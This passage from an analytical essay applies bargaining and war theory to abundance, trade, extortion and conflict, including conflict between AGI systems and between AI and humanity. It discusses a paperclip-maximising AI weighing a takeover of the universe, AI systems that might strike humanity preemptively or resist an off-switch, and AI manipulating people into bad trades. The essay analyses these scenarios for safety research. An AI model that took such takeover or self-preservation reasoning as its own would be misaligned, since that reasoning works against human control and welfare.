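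The result also depends on what the loser keeps. The 8 per cent figure assumes that a failed grab costs A the entire expansion. If the expansion goes ahead anyway and the loser still gets a tenth of it, A gains 7.64 points even when the grab fails, and grabbing is worthwhile until the risk reaches 27 per cent. This threshold is the same whether the total is 1, 10 or 1,000, because growth now adds the same number of points to every outcome. Drexler's argument is therefore much stronger for a conflict that could wreck the expansion, such as a nuclear war, than for a lawsuit or an election whose loser gets richer along with everyone else.

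### Goals that do not level off

Logarithmic payoffs may suit a person buying comforts, but for a machine that only makes paperclips, the billionth clip is worth as much as the first. If A's payoff is the number of units it holds, it gains 499.5 from half of the new total and 899.5 from 90 per cent. Grabbing then has the higher expected payoff unless the risk of failure exceeds about 44 per cent. Further growth barely changes this threshold, because 90 per cent of a larger total is still 1.8 times half of it.

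Developers could try to build AI systems whose payoffs do level off. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from a research organisation, imagines an AI that wants paperclips and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If its payoff rises in proportion to its resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying, and it might not believe the offer. The paper recommends training AI systems to have payoffs close to

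u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the payoff levels off. No amount of wealth can raise this payoff above 1, so a 50 per cent chance of the universe is worth 0.5. With α = 0.01, a 51 per cent chance of receiving $394 is worth slightly more. People could therefore buy the cooperation of an AI that was only 51 per cent sure they would pay, and they could do it for about 10 cents a day. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the price would be about $3.94 million. Such payoffs would help Drexler too. In the example of A and B, a payoff of this form with α = 0.01 per unit means that a risk of failure of just 0.7 per cent is enough to make grabbing a bad bet.

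The scheme works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to receive the payment than to win. It fails if the AI is nearly certain of winning, which is the case that worries people who expect AI to use force. It also requires that caution learned on small bets carry over to the largest bet imaginable. Forethought says this happened substantially but imperfectly in its first experiments with language models. The caution has to come from training, because abundance alone would not make a paperclip-maximizing AI settle for fewer paperclips.

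Abundance may even push agents toward competition. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another Forethought publication, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider people who are millions of times richer than anyone is now. These people will satisfy the wants that level off quickly and spend the rest of their wealth on wants that level off slowly or not at all. Some of those wants may be altruistic, but a person could also want twice as many years of bliss, a thousand more copies of themselves, or galaxies to own as collector's items. Billionaires today give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't much raise the share people give.

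A small change to the example shows how this could undo Drexler's argument. Suppose A has logarithmic payoffs but also gets 0.01 points for every unit it holds. When the total is 1, this extra term has almost no effect. If the total grows to 100, a risk of failure above 15 per cent is enough to deter a grab. At 1,000 the risk has to exceed 24 per cent, and at 10,000 it has to exceed 39 per cent. Beyond a certain point, more abundance makes A more willing to fight, because the extra term keeps growing at the same rate and comes to outweigh the logarithmic one.

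This gives the parties a reason to settle early. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may get most of what they want from a modest share if they bargain before they are rich, but are much harder to satisfy afterwards. Drexler's argument similarly works only if the parties understand the coming expansion before it arrives.

### Status and power

The contest stays zero-sum for an agent that cares only about its percentage of the total, however much the total grows. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival has.

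Drexler replies that growth can make everyone richer without changing their ranking. In the 2018 talk, he describes a future in which billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor stay at the bottom but have orbital spacecraft. This should satisfy anyone who wants to be comfortable and keep their present rank, but it helps less with people who want to rise, because someone else must then fall.

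Many agents presumably want both wealth and status. Suppose A's payoff also includes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its holdings to B's. An equal split of the 1,000 units still gains A 9.97 points, but taking 90 per cent gains it 13.98, because A also values having nine times as much as B. If a failed grab puts both parties back where they began, trying for 90 per cent is better for A than an equal split until the risk of failure passes 29 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when A cares only about wealth. An interest in status therefore weakens the argument but does not defeat it, as long as A also cares about what it would lose. Drexler considers the desire for power over other people a harder problem than the desire for status, and thinks it is connected to security.

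### Fear of a richer neighbour

Even a party that wants only comfort may object to another's wealth. In the talk, Drexler says people mind when others have great resources and security because the owners tend to use them at other people's expense. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states the limits of his theory more directly: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

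Suppose a defender can hold off an attacker that uses up to three times as many resources. If A gets 900 units and B gets 100, B can hold off an attack of 300 units, but A could attack with all 900. A could therefore conquer B even though B is 200 times richer than before. Multiplying both holdings by another thousand would leave B just as exposed, because its security depends on the ratio between them. So B has reason to resist a division that would make it enormously rich, and if A knows this, A has reason to arm. Theorists call this the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other.

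B would be safe if a defender could hold off an attacker that spends ten times as much, and Drexler hopes AI will make something like this possible. He imagines parties using AI to design and build defensive systems quickly and on a huge scale. Inspections would reveal whether a rival is preparing to strike, without exposing its other secrets. A commenter on *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, paraphrasing Drexler, says inspection matters so much because outsiders have historically found it hard to tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one. If a party could prove that its systems can only defend, its neighbours could let it spend as much as it liked on them.

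This hope depends on technology that nobody has built yet, and the period before it exists may be the most dangerous. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, warns of first-strike instability. If one military power believes that a rival will soon be able to take over the world with AI, it has a reason to destroy the rival first. The belief creates this danger even if no such AI is possible. The prospect of vast growth could make this worse, because the growth would come from the same technology that the parties fear.

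The prospect of abundance does not yet seem to have calmed governments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of AI companies and the other between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Drexler could answer that his argument applies only to parties who take the expansion seriously, which he says policymakers do not. He proposes that analysts work out cooperative plans now, so that leaders can turn to them when events discredit the old assumptions. He also admits that conflict over religion, ethnicity and old grievances could continue indefinitely even if competition for resources disappeared.

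### How long growth could last

Physics limits how much the total can grow. Humanity uses energy at a rate of roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶, which is 19 trillion times as much. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, the time it takes to reach the Sun's whole output is

t = ln(1.9 × 10¹³) / ln(1 + g)

At 3.5 per cent a year, this comes to about 890 years. At 30 per cent, which some people think an AI-run economy could reach, it is about 117 years.

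The next doubling would then require another star, and the nearest is more than four light-years away. An economy that grew by 30 per cent a year would need the output of a second Sun less than three years after using up the first, which is too soon for any ship to reach another star. Even a slower economy would have to level off eventually, because the volume of space that ships can reach grows at most with the cube of the time they travel, and steady percentage growth always overtakes cubic growth.

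When growth stops, A and B again divide a fixed total. They would have more to lose from a war that destroyed what they had built, but either could once again try to seize resources without bloodshed and lose little if the attempt failed. A settlement they reached during the expansion would have to hold after the conditions that made it attractive had ended.

A ceiling that is centuries away may hardly matter to today's decision-makers. But Drexler also needs the expansion to come quickly enough to count as one step, and while faster growth strengthens the motive for peace, it also brings the ceiling closer. At 3.5 per cent a year, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years, which is longer than anyone plans for. At 30 per cent, it takes 26 years, which a government might conceivably treat as a single decision, but the economy would then reach the limit of the Sun's output within another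 century.

Energy isn't the only measure of wealth, and people may keep finding better uses for a fixed supply of it. But some things people fight over, such as a particular holy site or the land around it, do not grow. Drexler said in his talk that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of great abundance. That is plausible for the oil and the fish, but less so for a government that wants the islands because it regards them as its own.

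### Trade between agents with different values

Agents who always want more can still gain from trading with each other if they want different things. *Convergence and Compromise* imagines a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, and some owners refuse to sell, but he could still acquire most of the coins because he wants them much more than most of their owners do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies the same idea to power struggles between groups with opposed values, and recommends stronger institutions for reaching compromises.

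The gains from trade could be enormous on a cosmic scale. Suppose one group cares only about making the Milky Way a pleasant place to live, while another wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy beings. If they split every galaxy in half, each gets about 50 per cent of what it wants, but if the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes everything else, both get nearly 100 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect agents to keep differing in which resources they prefer, where and how soon they want them, and how much risk they will accept. But one common reason for trading today may fade, because investors with equally good AI advisers would disagree less about the future.

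Two groups can also share the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group considers this society 80 per cent as good as the one it would have designed alone. Pooling everything then gives each group 80 per cent of what it wants, while splitting the resources equally gives each 50 per cent. If each group considers the shared society only 40 per cent as good, both do better by splitting.

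Moorhouse and MacAskill think the second case is more likely when both groups have very particular goals and payoffs that rise in proportion to resources. Superficially similar groups may have the least to offer each other. Two people who want to worship different gods cannot worship both at once, but either could strike a good bargain with someone who mainly cares about the environment. Even agents with nothing else in common would save resources by working together on things they both need, such as scientific knowledge or protection against a common danger.

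### What threats do to trade

The same differences that make trade profitable also make extortion possible. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. If he gives in, the resources go to something he doesn't value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice didn't exist, which would not be true of an ordinary trade.

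A few executed threats could cancel most of the gains from trade, because many people think bad things count for more than good things. Suppose Bob thinks a unit of resources spent on cruelty does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If the world spends 99 per cent of its resources well and 1 per cent on carrying out threats, Bob will think the harm slightly outweighs the good. If he instead always gives in to Alice's threats, he may gradually lose most of what he owns. Decent agents are especially vulnerable because they are less willing to make threats themselves.

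Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would agree to a law against extortion, or that such a law would last. They say they have not studied the subject closely, and little has been published on it, partly because people worry that spreading the research could make threats more common. Agents that make firm commitments can also run into problems if their commitments conflict. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think trade is the most likely route to a very good future, but only if the parties can prevent threats and power doesn't become concentrated in a few hands.

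### Voluntary cooperation and bad bargains

The Foresight Institute would rely on rules rather than on what agents want. It argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people and institutions that mostly get what they want from each other by asking and paying for it. It would rather bring AI systems into this arrangement than build a single dominant AI and try to give it the right values. An agent that wants more resources does little harm if it can get them only by offering something others will accept. As long as each agent is a small part of the whole, it has a reason to uphold the rules, because it depends on the others to get things done.

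The chapter compares this with the United States constitution, whose framers did not trust officials to be good and so set institutions against each other to limit the power of each. But such checks give little protection against an agent that has become more powerful than the rest.

Voluntary exchange also does not guarantee that people can earn a living from their labour. The economist Robin Hanson argues that they could live well off their property if the law kept AI systems from taking it. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* argues that such protection would be unlikely to last, even if AI advanced slowly and many organisations shared the benefits. It cites the nomadic peoples whom farming societies pushed aside by force.

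People can also lose their property by agreeing to give it away. Suppose an AI system persuades someone to pay 10 units for a service that costs 1 to provide and turns out to be worth 6 to the buyer. The seller gains 9 units and the buyer loses 4. Both consented, and the total rose by 5, but the trade was not a Pareto improvement. A person who lost 1 per cent of their wealth each year in trades like this would have about 37 per cent left after a century, while the world grew richer. Critics of the voluntary view add that firms already legally use manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying, and that much more capable agents could use the same methods far more effectively.

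A person could use an AI adviser to spot bad bargains, as the wealthy use lawyers now. The adviser would have to identify what is good for its client even when the client is wrong about that, and the client would have to trust the adviser. Building such an adviser requires solving much of the problem of giving an AI the right values, and voluntary exchange was supposed to make solving that problem unnecessary.

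## The case that intelligent agents can still fail to settle

Two parties can know that a fight would waste part of what they both want and still end up fighting, as states repeatedly do. If both sides expect a war to be destructive, they could agree in advance on its likely result and avoid the damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that an explanation of war has to show what kept the two sides from a settlement that both would have preferred, and that most standard explanations fail to do this. For example, the lack of a world government to stop states from using force doesn't explain why they failed to settle, and neither does each side's expectation that it would gain more than it lost.

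Fearon asks what could make rational parties fight. He sets aside wars that leaders start irrationally, or because others will suffer the harm instead of them, though he thinks both kinds matter. If something can cause war even between perfectly rational parties, making the parties more intelligent won't remove it.

### The bargaining range

A and B dispute a prize whose value we set at 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the fight costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers a settlement that gives it a share x if x is more than p − c_A. B, which gets 1 − x, prefers the settlement if x is less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer any x in the range

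p − c_A < x < p + c_B

For a prize of 100, with p = 0.6 and costs of 10 each, A's share can be anywhere between 50 and 70. The range is as wide as the total cost of fighting, as in the first section's example, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There is one true probability that A would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. Neither party enjoys gambling for its own sake. And the parties can divide the prize finely enough that some division falls inside the range.

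### Private information

Suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. A's chance of winning is 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one, and each side still loses 10 by fighting. A makes a single demand, which B can accept or reject by going to war.

A strong B expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it will let A have up to 50. A weak B expects only 20 − 10 = 10, so it will let A have up to 90.

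| A demands | A's payoff if B is weak | A's payoff if B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 (B accepts) | 50 (B accepts) |
| 90 | 90 (B accepts) | 30 (B fights) |

If A thinks B is weak with probability q, demanding 90 is worth 90q + 30(1 − q) to A on average. That is more than the 50 A can get safely when q is above one third. At even odds, demanding 90 is worth 60, so a rational A does it and faces a 50 per cent chance of war. *War Is in the Error Term* concludes that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, A makes the same demand either way, and war depends on whether B is weak.

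A can't learn B's strength by asking, because a weak B would also claim to be strong to get A to demand 50 instead of 90. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, statements that don't themselves affect either side's payoff generally change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

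To convince A of its strength, a strong B has to do something that a weak B would not copy. Suppose that once A is sure of B's strength, the two settle in the middle of the range, which gives a weak B 20 and a strong B 60. A display that uses up resources doesn't help, because a weak B would give up as much as 40 to pass for strong, while a strong B would give up at most 10, since it can get 50 by fighting. Running a risk of war works better, because a strong B has less to fear from war. If B mobilises its army and thereby starts a war with probability r, a weak B that copies this move expects 10r + 60(1 − r). This falls to the 20 it would get without copying only when r reaches 0.8, so mobilising convinces A only if it leads to war at least four times in five. These numbers are extreme, but Fearon's general conclusion is that costly signals don't usually eliminate the risk of war and may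 even increase it.

Sometimes a party can't reveal its strength without reducing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own recent reforms. It was willing to compromise if Russia would, but the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army. Japan also couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

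Parties may also disagree about who would win. If A and B are both sure of victory, each will hold out for at least 90 of the 100 units, and no division will satisfy both. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who holds that fully rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from private information or from the limits of someone's reasoning. Fearon suspects that poor reasoning may matter more. If private information often mattered, leaders who met unexpected toughness in a crisis would lower their estimate of their chances of winning, and he knows of no clear case in which they did.

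### Shifts in power

Sharing every fact will not prevent a war if the balance of power is about to change and neither side can make a binding promise. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units in each of two periods. A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 now but will fall to 0.1 in the second period, and both sides know this. If they fight now, each side would lose 10 units and the winner would get all 100 units in both periods.

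If A fights now, it expects 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110. If it waits, B can give it at most all 100 units in the first period. In the second period, fighting will be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to A, so B can demand everything and A will accept. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 to A, so it attacks.

Yet the war leaves B with an expected 70, and both sides would do better under a binding deal that gave A 60 units in each period, for totals of 120 for A and 80 for B. B would gladly promise this now, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. A fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept then, even though it understands B perfectly and has no need to fear an attack.

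In the example, B makes the final demand, as the side whose power is rising does in Fearon's model. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks how much the rising side could credibly concede under any form of bargaining. B can get 80 by fighting in the second period, so it could credibly leave A the other 20. Peace would then be worth up to 120 to A, so A need not attack. For Powell, war becomes unavoidable when what the declining side can get by fighting now, plus what the rising side can get by fighting later, exceeds the total to be divided. Here the sum is 110 + 80 = 190, less than the total of 200. If A's chance of winning now were 0.7, the sum would be 130 + 80 = 210, and the two would fight under either model.

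A large change in power is thus more dangerous when it happens all at once than when it is spread over many periods. The rising side can also protect itself by giving up some of its growth. In Fearon's version of the example, A would keep the peace if its chance of winning in the second period fell only to 0.2, because it could then count on 10 units. By an old diplomatic custom, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to reduce the rivals' motive to attack.

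An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins a single contest over 100 units with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will hold back only if it gets at least 65 units, and B will hold back only if A gets at most 55, so no division restrains both. Powell points out that waiting shifts power to the rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars. He thinks it usually makes other causes worse by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would accept.

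Sometimes a settlement would itself shift the balance of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. According to Powell, Fearon later showed that a weakening side can make a long series of small concessions without fighting, as long as each one changes the chance of winning a war only slightly. War is a greater danger when the disputed object, such as a mountain pass, can change that chance abruptly. If war would destroy a fifth of what the parties are fighting over, Powell calculates that the chance of winning must jump by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

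### Prizes that the parties cannot divide

Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war but doubts that this is common, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another, or take turns. They could also hold a lottery, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate cause. The parties could always draw lots, but they cannot rely on each other to accept the result. Suppose again that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that each side would lose 10 by fighting. A lottery with the same odds is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war is worth only 50 and 30. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, and fighting is still worth 50 to it, so it will go to war unless something forces it to accept the result.

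### When peace is costly or leaders gain from war

Most of these models treat deterrence as free, but a party may have to pay for arms year after year to deter a rival. Powell argues that it may then prefer a single attempt to eliminate the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

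Powell also considers parties made up of competing factions. Suppose states A and B are dividing 100 units of resources, and a faction governs A. The faction in power keeps 90 per cent of A's resources, and the other gets 10 per cent. The governing faction has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if A settles, and a 90 per cent chance if A fights and wins. A war would destroy 20 units, leaving 80 for the winner, and A would win with probability 0.6. B expects 32 units from war, so it would concede at most 68 to avoid it. The governing faction expects 34 units from that settlement but about 39 from war. It therefore chooses war, although A as a whole would be better off with 68 units than with the 48 it can expect from fighting. A promise from the other faction to share the gains from peace would solve the problem, if anyone could enforce it.

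### Why capable AI systems might still fight

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, attributes costly conflict between rational agents to one of three causes, apart from a few cases he considers implausible:

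- private information that the agents cannot disclose or have no incentive to disclose;
- inability to make a credible commitment to a peaceful settlement;
- miscoordination, in which the agents could settle but their choices don't fit together.

Fearon gives miscoordination little weight because he thinks a small number of states could easily solve a Stag Hunt by talking. Clifton includes it because rational agents may still guess wrong about each other's plans. In the game of Chicken from the first section, a driver does best to hold course if the other is more likely than not to swerve. If each driver believes this about the other, both hold course and crash, though neither has made an error in reasoning. Agents that have already committed to incompatible demands can fail in the same way. Clifton's argument that the list is complete is informal and covers only agents that maximise their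 expected payoff.

AI systems may be able to settle in ways people can't, such as by letting a rival inspect a copy of them. If B could prove its strength, a strong B would often do so. A would then take silence as a sign of weakness and demand 90, which a weak B would accept, avoiding a fight. But this can fail if the proof also exposes a weakness, as revealing Japan's war plans would have done in 1904.

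Clifton gives three reasons why capable systems might fight anyway. Early in the development of AGI, making a system more transparent may take time and effort, which may cause it to fall behind a less transparent rival. AI systems may also be able to start destructive conflicts before they can scrutinise each other or redesign themselves. And some facts about a very complex agent may be impossible to summarise. If the only way to learn how willing it is to fight is to run simulations of its choices that take a lot of computation, others may never be able to check what it discloses.

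The pressure to keep up and the lag in peacemaking abilities might be temporary, but a war in the meantime could do permanent damage. The limits on computation could last no matter how capable the systems become, but Clifton presents them only as a possibility.

### Preferences that make conflict more likely

Agents may also fight because, given their preferences, they lose little by it. Clifton calls preferences conflict-prone if they shrink the set of settlements an agent prefers to conflict. A purely spiteful agent tries to minimise another agent's payoff. An unforgiving one would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions make other causes of war worse.

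In the case where A is unsure of B's strength, suppose A now subtracts half of B's payoff from its own. The safe demand gives A 50 − 25 = 25. Demanding 90 gives it 90 − 5 = 85 if B is weak, and 30 − 25 = 5 if B is strong and fights. A will now demand 90 if it thinks the probability that B is weak is above one quarter, instead of one third. A loses as many resources in a war as before, but B's losses now offset part of A's.

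A taste for risk can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose a fight destroys 20 of 100 units, the winner takes the remaining 80, and each agent's payoff is the square of what it receives, which makes it favor gambles. If A wins with probability 0.6, A will accept no less than about 62 units and B no less than about 51, so no split of the 100 units satisfies both. As Powell notes, even gamblers would prefer a peaceful lottery with the same odds, because its winner would receive all 100 units. But like other parties, they would have difficulty making the loser accept the result.

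Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can improve its ranking by giving up some of its own score to lower its opponents' scores by more. Evolutionary theorists have used the same reasoning to explain how spite could arise in animals. An AI system that learns from human behaviour might also copy biases that people would not endorse on reflection. Clifton suggests that developers identify and remove training environments that reward such preferences, as long as this does not make the agents less competitive.

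### War between AI systems and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) uses the bargaining model to ask whether AI systems and people would fight. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing by fighting us, so the model would be of little use. He therefore doesn't answer people who expect a superintelligence to take what it wants by force.

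Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to misjudge each other's strength. Multiple-choice test scores do not measure an AI system's chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought such a war, and much of it might take place over computer networks instead of territory. Biological weapons may be useless against machines, and the machines may make decisions in fractions of a second. Developers also understand little about how AI systems reach their goals, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations.

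He acknowledges that these difficulties don't show that the two sides would disagree. If both think they are equally likely to win, they can still divide the prize evenly. He adds that people and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, that each side may bluff, and that people may be overconfident. A government that regards AI systems as obedient tools may put its chance of victory at 100 per cent and see no need to bargain. Human overconfidence is the most worrying of these three problems, because it could persist however well the AI systems reason.

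Goldstein also worries about how fast the balance of power could shift. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and systems that help build better systems could make progress even faster. Humanity would then be the declining side, so in Fearon's model we would have the motive to attack first. An AI that expected our attack might strike before we did.

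Goldstein cites Fearon's later work to argue that sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous. That work is about concessions that change the balance of power, whereas AI systems may improve without any concession from humans. Powell's condition supports Goldstein's conclusion more directly, because it covers growth that would happen anyway and predicts war when the change in a single period is too large. Some possible bargains would also shift power, such as letting AI systems improve themselves, which would strengthen them, or having them accept an off-switch, which would weaken them.

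*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* also argues that when states race to build superintelligence, the risk of a first strike comes more from commitment problems than from hidden information.

Once a war has begun, the two sides may be unable to limit it. Goldstein models this as a Stag Hunt in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

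Human enemies have often limited their fighting through what Schelling called focal points, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. Rivers, national borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can all work this way. Limits are easier to reach when they bind both sides similarly. For example, a state may spare enemy civilians so that its enemy will spare its own. Such limits might be harder to find between humans and AI systems, which might have no civilians or cities and whose data centres might stand inside human cities.

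Goldstein's proposals follow from these three problems:

- **Misjudged strength:** People could measure military abilities better, learn more about how AI systems work, run war games, and build systems that analyse evidence as people do.
- **Shifts in power:** People could limit how fast AI abilities grow and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems.
- **Missing limits:** People could give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, separate military systems from civilian ones, and publish a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers.

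He also recommends trade, legal rights and a role for AI systems in democratic politics. Not all of his ideas fit together. He suggests making AI systems similar to people so that the two sides can find common limits, but different from each other so that they struggle to unite against people. A separate territory would give both sides a border to respect, but it might also help the AI systems organise as a state. Limiting growth addresses the commitment problem most directly, but someone would have to enforce the limit on every developer.

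### What greater intelligence would change

Better reasoning would remove some causes of war. Agents that estimate their chances well will not both be certain of victory, and they can think of payments, exchanges and lotteries that human negotiators overlook. If Fearon is right that leaders often misjudge a war because it is so complex, better reasoning could prevent many conflicts, but only if both sides reason well.

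Knowing more about a rival is not always safer. Suppose A can test B's strength before making a demand, and the test is equally accurate whether B is weak or strong. A demands 90 if the test indicates that B is weak and 50 if it indicates that B is strong.

| Accuracy of the test | Risk of war if B is weak with probability 1/2 | Risk of war if B is weak with probability 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 0% |
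| 70% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When B is probably strong and A cannot test B's strength, A makes the safe demand and avoids war. With a fairly accurate test, A may demand more when the result indicates that B is weak, which can lead to war if the result is wrong. This supports Clifton's warning that small improvements in disclosure could make conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure would prevent conflicts that arise from private information. More capable systems might also get better at hiding their strength, which would make any test less accurate.

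Better forecasts don't help when the cause is a shift in power, because A attacks when it foresees its decline. Powell makes a related point about Britain in the 1930s. While British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted, they made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. They went to war after they became more confident that no acceptable concession would. Long civil wars also suggest that information is not the only problem, since fighters usually understand each other's strength after a few years but keep fighting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object, however, that explanations based on commitment don't explain why wars end, because they don't show how fighting resolves the commitment problem.

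Greater capability could make this cause worse, because rapid progress is itself a shift in power. It could also change how much damage a war does to each side. If that damage fell from 10 to 2, A's safe demand would be 42 and its risky one 82, and a war with a strong B would be worth 38 to A. A would then make the risky demand if it thought the probability that B was weak was above one in eleven, instead of one in three. If the damage rose to 30, A would make the risky demand only when that probability was above two thirds. AI systems that learned to disable a rival precisely and with little damage to themselves would therefore have more reason to risk a war, and systems that could do so only with ruinous damage to themselves would have less.

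## Whether agents can make their promises binding

Several of the conflicts in the last section, such as wars over a coming shift in power, start because one side cannot rely on the other to keep a deal. People keep many promises because they will meet again or because a court will enforce them. AI systems might also make their promises credible in ways that people can't, such as by showing a rival their code or rewriting their own goals. But an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat, and two agents bound to incompatible demands will fight even if both would rather settle.

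### Meeting again

An agent may keep a promise because breaking it would lose it the other side's future cooperation. Suppose two agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, and each follows the grim trigger rule, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Each agent values a payoff in the next round at only a fraction δ, called the discount factor, of the same payoff now, because the agent is impatient or because the next round may never happen.

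Always cooperating brings R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, the threshold is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third. If δ reflects only the chance of meeting again, cooperation can last as long as that chance is at least one in three. The threshold is higher in the contest over 100 units, where T = 100, R = 50 and P = 40 give 50/60, or about 83 per cent. If a fight left each agent with only 10 units on average, the threshold would fall to about 56 per cent, because the punishment for cheating would be more severe.

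Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. Cooperation also requires that each agent can see whether the other has cheated, and that they don't know which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round ten, neither has a reason to cooperate in round ten. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

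The formula also assumes that the victim of a betrayal survives to punish it. Suppose one agent can try to eliminate the other and take all 100 units in every later round. If success is certain, it gets 100 a round instead of the 50 it would get by sharing, so attacking is better at any discount factor. If it succeeds with probability q, and failure leads to permanent fighting at 40 a round, the attempt is worth 40 + 60q a round on average, which is more than 50 whenever q is above one sixth. The discount factor doesn't affect this threshold, so a patient agent is as ready to attack as an impatient one. If failure meant the attacker's own elimination, q would have to be above one half for an attack to be worthwhile.

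In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to repetition and other ways of supporting cooperation. Six models played four social dilemmas in every possible pairing. In a single round with nothing to enforce cooperation, all the models always defected. Repetition increased cooperation, but this cooperation fell sharply when a model's partners varied.

Agents that keep changing partners can still cooperate if each new partner sees their record. But a count of past defections may not be enough, because an agent that defected to punish a cheat has the same count as the cheat. The record may also need to show who each past partner was and what that partner had done before.

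### A race that ends the game

Countries racing to build AGI may not get another round after one succeeds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

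A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20. The countries are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma if c = 10, and in a Stag Hunt, where neither wants to accelerate first, if c = 30. But even a very large c does not deter a country that expects its rival to accelerate, because the country will lose c whatever it does.

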